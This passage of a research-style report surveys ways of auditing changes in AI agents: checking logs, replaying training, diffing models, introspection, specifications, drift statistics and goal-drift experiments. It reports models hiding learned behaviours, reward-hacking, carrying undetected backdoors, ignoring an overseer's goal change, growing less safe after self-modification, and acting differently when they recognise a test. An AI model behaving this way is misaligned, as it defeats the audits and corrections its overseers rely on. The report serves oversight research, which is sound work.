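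Careful reading is a poor way to find such faults. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people which logs had been altered. The AI model that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

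Checking the log against a second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger, outside the harness, of the messages between harness and model, and compared it with the log in both directions. On logs they had not used to develop the method, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

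Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this weakness affects every log with a single author. Suppose someone changed the agent's instructions three times in one possible history and four times in another, and the agent failed to log the fourth change. The two logs are identical, so no method that reads only the log can distinguish the two histories. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they are identical too. The proof assumes that the agent may omit events but never invents them, but Dai's experiment with aider shows that a harness can omit events and invent them.

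One authenticated change missing from the log is enough to refute a claim that the log is complete, but confirming the claim takes an independent record that would have captured every change. Without such a record, Zhao's method returns "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing evidence.

A backup system could compute the hash of the purchasing agent's SOUL.md every night. If the hash changes on 5 May and the log has no entry for that day, the log is incomplete. But nightly hashes would miss an edit that someone made in the morning and reversed by noon. OpenClaw puts the file into the model's context on every turn, so a ledger like Dai's should catch such an edit by recording each version the model received. The ledger would not contain the reason for an edit, and it might not show that the provider had put new weights behind the same model name.

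### Replaying the training

Weights can be hashed like any other file, so an auditor can check that the company's "May weights" are exactly the ones it had in May. The hash gives no information about how the company got from those weights to the June ones. For that, researchers have developed methods based on repeating parts of the training. The first, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021 and was meant to settle who had trained a model:

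1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. It also keeps the code, the settings and the data in the order it used them.
2. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one and repeats the training steps between them.
3. The auditor compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The results of the original and the replay never match exactly, because computer hardware introduces small random differences. The auditor therefore divides the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units in both the original and the replay, and the results are 0.3 apart, the error is 0.03. If the developer secretly used other data, the results might be 6 apart, for an error of 0.6.

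Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tackled the harder problem of proving which data produced a set of weights, even against a developer willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original training. The most direct check would be to repeat the entire training, but that would take as much computation as the training did, so they looked for tests that needed less computation and could be run on every segment.

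A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and one test uses this to check the developer's record. If the developer correctly reports the data used in a segment of training, the gap between how well the model predicts that data and how well it predicts unseen text should jump at the next checkpoint. Made-up checkpoints show no such jump, even when the auditor tests only 1% of the data. Another test measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which reveals when a developer has joined two separate training runs and presented them as one.

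The developer must also shuffle the training data into an order computed from the hashes of all the examples, so changing one example changes the whole order. This prevents the developer from designing a false data set that leads to the same weights, because the developer can't know in advance what the weights will be when each example is used.

The tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the auditor replays. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on a model with 124 million weights, trained in 18 segments. They found that the test on recent data can't detect secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the secret data to test. Replaying a segment can detect them if the auditor picks the right one. If a developer hid data in 9 of the 18 segments, replaying three at random would have a 90% chance of catching it. If the developer hid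 data in only one, the chance would be 17%. A large addition to one segment also makes the weights move unusually far, but a modest addition to a few segments can escape every test. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't find a planted backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain input.

This limit matters for the purchasing agent, since a few dozen orders might be enough to create a preference for a vendor. But fine-tuning on a small set of orders takes little compute, so an auditor with the May weights, the orders, the settings and similar hardware could rerun all of the June training and check whether it produces the June weights.

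A system that learns continually is harder to check. The method extends to a series of data sets if the developer fixes each one before training on it, but Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance. Cursor trains Composer with reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't cover it. An auditor would also need access to the training data and weights, which companies usually keep secret.

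Choi and colleagues offered their tests as a first proposal and did not prove that the tests resist every attack. Even the materials for an ordinary replay are often unavailable. Of 24 automated research systems, Ding and colleagues found published code for 83%, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### Comparing two versions from the inside

A successful replay shows which data produced the weights, but an auditor may also want to know what the model learned from that data. Model diffing compares two versions' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a tool called a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of concepts for both versions and finds how each version represents each concept. Some concepts are common to both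 versions, and others appear only in the old one or only in the new one.

The method can wrongly identify a concept as new. To keep the dictionary simple, its training penalises using many concepts at once. This penalty can erase a concept from the old version's side even though the old version uses it. An auditor could then record a goal as new when the model already had it.

One way to test a finding about a concept inside a model is to strengthen or weaken that concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this when comparing models from different developers. Another language model had written the concept descriptions, so the test also helped to check them.

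*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarises a growing body of work showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has, with the changes concentrated in the later layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject is particularly visible. The purchasing agent's fine-tuning in June was narrow, so comparing activations from before and after it might well show that it concerned purchasing. Finding out that it had created a preference for one vendor would presumably be harder.

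Researchers have also begun to turn differences in activations directly into sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such a sentence is trustworthy only if changes in the activations lead to corresponding changes in the description, which no earlier work had tested. Researchers also train these tools on one model and then have to apply them to its fine-tuned successors, where the descriptions may be wrong, just as the probe may give wrong readings on the agent's June weights.

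### Asking the model what changed

Asking the model how it has changed would be much simpler. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour without being trained to. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability unreliable, and later experiments support this.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, defined the task of answering any question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which kept mentioning a particular topic, such as basketball, only after the user entered a secret code. A version with 4 billion weights scored 1.21 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, when asked without the code what topic it had been trained on.

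The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of these versions to make it report its topic. On 100 versions not used in its training, the average score rose to 4.76. But an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right.

Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a much wider range of behaviours and tested it on 56 models that were also trained to deny what they had learned. With the adapter and ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter has a high false-positive rate and often attributes behaviours from its own training examples to models that don't have them.

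Another test is closer to the problem of recording a change of goal. It used a model trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, which is a program that scores answers during training. The model reported 16 of its 52 learned habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model, so an auditor could have listed every habit it reported without learning its goal.

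In these experiments, researchers trained a chosen behaviour into a model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead studied side effects that nobody had chosen, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from a public website. They measured how each version's responses to harmful requests differed from the original's, then asked the version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither on a particular subject. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer, compared with 33% for random guessing.

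| Original model | What was new to the probe and adapter | Asking directly | Always answering "unchanged" | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Versions | 13% | 65% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3 | Subjects | 27% | 44% | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen3 | Both | 22% | 48% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 | Versions | 29% | 54% | 51% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 | Subjects | 23% | 45% | 65% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 | Both | 32% | 51% | 47% | 52% |

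Models that answered directly did worse than chance in all six settings. A model that always claimed to have become safer could score this badly, so the low scores don't show that the models knew the answer and concealed it. The adapter did better, but for Gemma 3 it barely beat the fixed answer when both the version and the subject were new. A probe did about as well in several settings, so the adapter's main advantage is that it can also explain its answer in sentences.

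Some results are more favourable to self-reports. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data can, and that its predictions change when its behaviour does. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models rated themselves as more harmful after training made them more harmful, and changed their ratings after retraining corrected their behaviour. Self-ratings like these could show that a model's character has changed between two versions, even if the model can't describe how.

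According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training models to predict their own behaviour made them better at it but also changed the behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training and compare the predictions with the new results. An auditor who wants a description of the June weights should attach an adapter to a copy and check the copy's answers against the original June version.

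Models are not especially good at checking their own records, either. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models notice edits to their written reasoning. They spotted edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own, with no statistically significant differences. If someone altered the purchasing agent's notes, the agent would probably be no better than another model at noticing. The agent's account of a change can suggest where to look, but an auditor still has to test the agent's behaviour.

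### Published specifications

Some developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, for example, releases dated versions of its Model Spec. Comparing two versions shows how the company's intentions changed, but not whether or when a particular model changed, because editing the document doesn't change the model's weights.

A claim that a model follows its specification is hard to check unless the claim is precise. By Zhao's standard, it has to specify the version of the specification, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. Even then, it is much easier to tell from records whether a model followed a rule like "a person must approve each order over €5,000" than one like "be honest about uncertainty", which requires someone to judge what the model wrote. Zhao also notes that the draft documentation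 guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, covers models and data sets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no set place for a rule about when an agent needs a person's approval.

A specification may also stop describing a model once someone else fine-tunes it. In Yoshida's tests, fine-tuning caused no measurable change in safety in 44% to 65% of cases, and made the model measurably safer or riskier in the rest. Many of the people who fine-tuned these models were probably trying to change something other than safety.

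### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only orders machine parts would probably not count as high-risk. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. A harness that kept the only log of its own actions could therefore have the required capability and still leave an auditor unable to check it.

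The Act also regulates changes to the system itself. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

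US law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

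Unlike a log, plans like these give an auditor a statement of the intended change written before it happened. Bradley's formula for changing goals could describe any change afterwards, a weakness that a written plan avoids. Suppose the company had written in May that the fine-tuning should reduce late deliveries and leave the choice between equally fast vendors unchanged. A new preference for the overseas vendor would then depart from the plan, whatever explanation the company or the agent gave in July.

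## Measuring drift across many revisions

If the company fine-tunes its purchasing agent every week instead of once in June, the agent can end up far from where it started even if each update keeps to its written plan. For example, one rule says that a person must approve each order over €5,000, and the company tests every version on 500 sample orders. The first version follows the rule in 95% of cases, and each update lowers the true rate by half a percentage point.

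### Why checks on single steps miss drift

Test results vary by chance, because 500 orders are only a sample. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. For the difference between two versions with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each tested on $n$ separate orders, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The table compares later versions with the first one.

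| Updates since the first version | True fall | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3.5 points | 1.6 points | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 points | 1.9 points | 5.3 |

The fall from one update is much smaller than the standard error, so it will look like noise in a test. Testers often set the alarm to go off 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A company that compares each version only with the previous one would then expect one false alarm in 20 updates of a stable agent. With this steady decline, it would expect fewer than two alarms, which is hard to distinguish from one.

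More testing helps but is expensive, because the company would have to test each version on about 16,000 orders for a half-point change to reach two standard errors. Testing both versions on the same 500 orders also reduces the noise, because only orders with different outcomes affect the comparison. But if 13 orders go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, the net loss is 3 orders, and the standard error is still almost 5 orders.

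Comparing each version with the first one reveals the decline by about the seventh update, without testing any extra orders. The company can also test the first version more thoroughly, since it only has to do so once. With 10,000 orders for the first version and 500 for each later one, the standard error of the difference starts at 1.0 points instead of 1.4. Twenty comparisons would still produce one false alarm on average if nothing had changed, so the company should repeat a bad result on fresh orders before acting on it.

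The size of the total change also helps show whether the updates have a common cause. If each update moved the rate up or down by half a point at random, after 20 updates the rate would typically be only 2.2 points from where it started. A fall of 10 points suggests that something in the training lowers the rate every time.

### Choosing what to compare with

The first version isn't always the right reference. In drug trials, a series of new drugs, each almost as good as the last, can end with a poor one. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies bio-creep in diagnostic software that keeps learning. It treats an update as acceptable if no measure of quality falls by more than a fixed margin and at least one rises.

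One simulation used a margin of 5 points and tracked the share of sick patients the software identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates would lower each by 12.5. Both measures declined under a policy that compared each update with the latest approved version.

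Comparing only with the first version failed in another simulation, where the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. By then it could lose most of its gains and still beat the original, so the policy did about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also limited the expected number of bad approvals over a series of updates. This caution lowered average performance in the second simulation, where the policy that compared with the latest version did best on average because it used a less demanding statistical test.

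Their rule suits measures where more is always better, such as the share of large orders that a person approves, but not a change of goal. Since April, the purchasing agent has been supposed to pay more for speed, so it should do worse than its March version on a test of low prices. A company that compared it only with the March version would count following the manager's instruction as drift.

The company therefore needs a separate reference for each property. In April the manager can replace the reference for price against delivery time and leave the one for the €5,000 rule unchanged. Whoever has authority over the goal should decide when to replace a reference. The agent and the engineers who produce the updates shouldn't, because they could clear a bad result by declaring the latest version the new standard. If they did that every week, the company would again be checking only single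 steps.

A fixed reference also keeps any faults it started with. The January version gave safety no particular priority, so the improvement after the accident in May also counts as drift when measured against it. The record should therefore show who changed each reference and why. After an authorised change, the company can still run the old tests to see how far the agent has moved in total, as long as nobody treats that distance as a fault in itself.

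### Drift within one context

Most experiments on goal drift use a single long run, in which the model's weights stay the same and only the context grows. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model then received news articles and e-mails in favour of the opposite goal, higher profit, though none contained an order to change goals.

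The researchers compared each model under pressure with the same model given the same goal and no pressure. A model that put 80% of its available budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with pressure had a drift score of 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores from 20 pairs of runs.

All four models drifted. Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the roles were reversed. A stronger prompt, which told the model that its assigned goal was its only goal and to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

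Small scores may not reflect real drift, because the researchers counted any change in the opposite direction as zero before averaging. A model that landed 0.1 above its reference in half the runs and 0.1 below it in the other half would score 0.05 without having drifted. This effect can't explain scores above 0.5.

In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The models were generally worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. Similarly, a test that looked only at the purchasing agent's new orders could miss a standing contract that the agent should have cancelled.

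To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then filled the first phase with a single repeated token, keeping the context just as long. This caused little drift in most models. Replacing the model's earlier replies with random text caused more. This suggests that models copy the pattern of the replies already in their context, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

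Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave them the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, to continue for 10 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

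This matters when a company replaces the model behind an agent. If the purchasing agent gets a better model but keeps its old conversation, the new model may continue the old one's habits. Testing the new model in an empty context would not reveal this. But the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where the models had to put patients in order, most of the models recovered from the weaker model's transcript.

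Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would accept a new goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited its prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. The models that ignored the edit would have had a perfect score for drift from the first goal, even though they should have switched. A low drift score is therefore good only if the goal was supposed to stay fixed.

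Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When the researchers stated explicitly that the model had to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held, GPT-5 mini's adherence went from imperfect to consistent. Most other models improved a little or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

An agent can also keep its goal but lose track of what the goal refers to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) treats this as a different kind of drift from losing the goal itself. The purchasing agent might still put delivery time first but confuse the fast vendor with the slow one. The fix would be to correct its vendor information, since repeating the goal wouldn't help.

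In all these experiments, starting a new context with the original prompt would remove the drift, because only the context had changed. Drift lasts only if it changes the agent's memory, instructions or weights.

### Changes that last

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows to complete a task).

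To study changes in weights, one group of researchers used models that write their own coding problems and train on them. All of them handled harmful requests less safely after this training, even though the problems contained no explicitly harmful material. The researchers also ran 200 steps of the training themselves and tested the model every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, a pattern that comparisons between neighbouring versions are likely to miss.

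Memory could cause a sudden change rather than a gradual one. In a simulated customer service job of 100 rounds, an agent behaved safely until round 60 and then failed abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A step-by-step check would catch such a jump if it included refund requests. This test used only ten questions, so each counted for ten percentage points, which is precise enough to show a collapse but not a slow decline.

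After a coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Another agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after twenty rounds of workflow optimisation. The new workflow looked harmless, since it only generated three answers and combined them. But the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often also the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

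The researchers tried a simple repair for several of these problems, and none restored the agent's original behaviour.

| What had changed | Repair | Measure | Before the change | After it | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Extra safety training | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
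| Workflow | Instruction to consider safety when combining answers | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

An instruction to assess each project's safety first helped more when agents had to vet software from the internet. The best model rejected 7.3% of projects that contained hidden malicious code without the instruction, and 69% with it.

These comparisons show that the agents became less safe, but language models vary from run to run, so a single failure after a change may not have been caused by it. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to trace failures to their causes. They built a simulated personal assistant with 89 files of e-mails, appointments, health records and other data. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first performed ordinary tasks and could change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented further changes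 and gave it new tasks that tested its safety. They used a second assistant that could not change itself as the baseline.

In the final set of 720 tests, the self-changing assistant failed 316 and the other assistant failed none. This gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the tests, using an automated search that rewrote the tasks until it found cases where the self-changing assistant failed and the other assistant stayed safe. The results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use.

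The results from every task the search tried are more informative. The self-changing assistant failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the unchanged one in 833, or 24%. The researchers calculated that the difference is highly significant, but their test treats the attempts as independent, and many were rewordings of the same task. Even these percentages don't estimate how often either assistant would fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

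Only the self-changing assistant failed in 514 cases, but only the unchanged one failed in 242, so one paired comparison is weak evidence that self-modification caused a particular failure. Das and colleagues also had a language model judge whether a failure came from a specific stored change, such as a new tool that removed private details only when asked to. But they acknowledge that their experiment can link failures only to self-modification as a whole. Testing one change requires a third assistant that differs from the self-changing one only in that change. For the purchasing agent, the company could run the same orders several times with and without the note "A second quote isn't worth the wait", leaving everything else in place.

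The self-changing assistants also completed more tasks, 47% against 36% in the final set, so preventing all self-modification would lose that benefit. The researchers instead built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and blocks answers that seem likely to cause harm. On test data from one model, Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful answers that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool.

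### Tests that need no correct answers

The tests so far require someone to decide which behaviour is right. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes tests that check only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. These tests are based on theorems showing that answers meet certain conditions if and only if some set of probabilities, or some utility function, could explain them.

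The first test uses Dutch books. The tester asks for the probabilities of several related events and finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked:

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{ij} - p_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$ and $b_i$ is the tester's stake on it, which is negative if the tester sells the bet. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are coherent exactly when $L(p) = 0$.

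Say the purchasing agent gives a probability of 0.7 that a part will arrive by Friday and 0.5 that it won't. The tester sells it a bet on each outcome that pays 50 cents, for 35 and 25 cents. The agent pays 60 cents and gets 50 back whether or not the part arrives by Friday, so it loses 10 cents and $L(p)$ is 0.1. The tester can calculate this loss without knowing whether the part arrived.

The second test uses choices made within a budget. In one week bearings cost €1 and belts €2, and the agent buys 2 bearings and 4 belts for €10, although 4 bearings and 2 belts would have cost €8. In another week the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 bearings and 2 belts for €10, although 2 bearings and 4 belts would have cost €8. Each week it passes up a cheaper bundle that it buys in the other week, so no single utility function can explain both purchases if the agent always prefers more parts to fewer.

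Economists measure the size of such a contradiction by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Here they would have to multiply the budgets by 0.8, which gives a score of 0.8. A score of 1 normally means there is no contradiction. Andrews reports that an earlier study found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, though on problems with only two goods. A third test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together explain a model's investments under uncertainty.

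Andrews stresses that a model that passes one of these tests could still have terrible goals. An agent that always buys as much as it can from the overseas vendor may be perfectly coherent. The tests also assume that a single decision-maker in a fixed role gives all the answers, which is false when they come from different versions of the model.

Suppose the March version of the purchasing agent makes the first purchase of bearings and belts, and the July version makes the second. Neither version contradicts itself, so each passes. Some utility function $U_{\text{March}}$ therefore explains the March choices and some $U_{\text{July}}$ explains the July choices, but the two functions can be related in any way, and could even be opposites. The same is true of probabilities. The March version might assign 0.9 to "the vendor is reliable" and 0.1 to its negation, while the July version assigns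 0.2 and 0.8, and no bookmaker could exploit either version alone.

A tester could pool the choices of both versions and check whether one utility function explains them all. In this example the pooled score is 0.8, so the goal must have changed. The score can't show whether anyone wanted the change, because an instruction from the manager to stock more bearings would produce the same score. A pooled score of 1 wouldn't prove that the goal stayed the same either, because many different utility functions can fit a limited number of choices.

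For beliefs, there is a test of the step between versions. A rational agent can't predict which way new evidence will move its opinion, as the earlier discussion of retraining explained. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They take many claims, record the model's probability for each before and after it reasons, and fit a straight line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

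where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier probability, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is the part the line doesn't explain. The score is the slope $\beta_1$. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more confident of whatever it already thought likely.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which models reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. Another language model estimated the probabilities from the text, so the results are about the beliefs a model expresses.

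He and colleagues measured changes within a single piece of reasoning, but a company could apply the same method to the versions before and after an update. If the June training only reinforces the purchasing agent's past choices, the slope across several hundred claims about vendors should be positive. The slope alone would miss some faults. If the training raised the probability that each vendor is reliable by 0.1, the slope would be zero and the whole change would appear in $\beta_0$. A single shift of this kind could reflect real news that affects every vendor, such as the end of a port strike, so it would be suspicious only if it happened repeatedly.

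This test has no counterpart for goals. No theorem requires changes of goal to be unpredictable, and the manager may announce one weeks ahead.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

Menon and colleagues found signs in some transcripts that a model had recognised the simulation as a test. If every version of the purchasing agent recognises test orders and follows the rules on them, comparisons with any reference will show no drift, even if the agent's handling of real orders has changed. Coherence tests have the same weakness because their artificial bets and budgets look nothing like ordinary purchasing.

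A system that keeps learning can also learn the test. If the company tests the agent on the same 500 orders every week, the agent may store notes about them, or they may end up in its training data. Its score could then stay at 95% while its real behaviour gets worse. Das and colleagues reduced this risk by switching off self-modification during safety tests and never showing the assistant its safety results. New test orders also help, but the company then has to run the reference version on them, so it needs a working copy of that version, not just its old scores.

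With such a copy, the company can use real orders as the test. Each week it runs the reference version on a random sample of orders, without carrying out the resulting decisions, and compares those decisions with the current agent's. The current agent made its choices during normal work, so it had no test to recognise. Changes in prices or suppliers affect both versions equally. An employee then has to review the orders where the two versions differ and decide which differences the company asked for.

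Even this can only find drift that already affects behaviour, so it would give no early warning of the sudden failure in Tětek's example of compounding errors.
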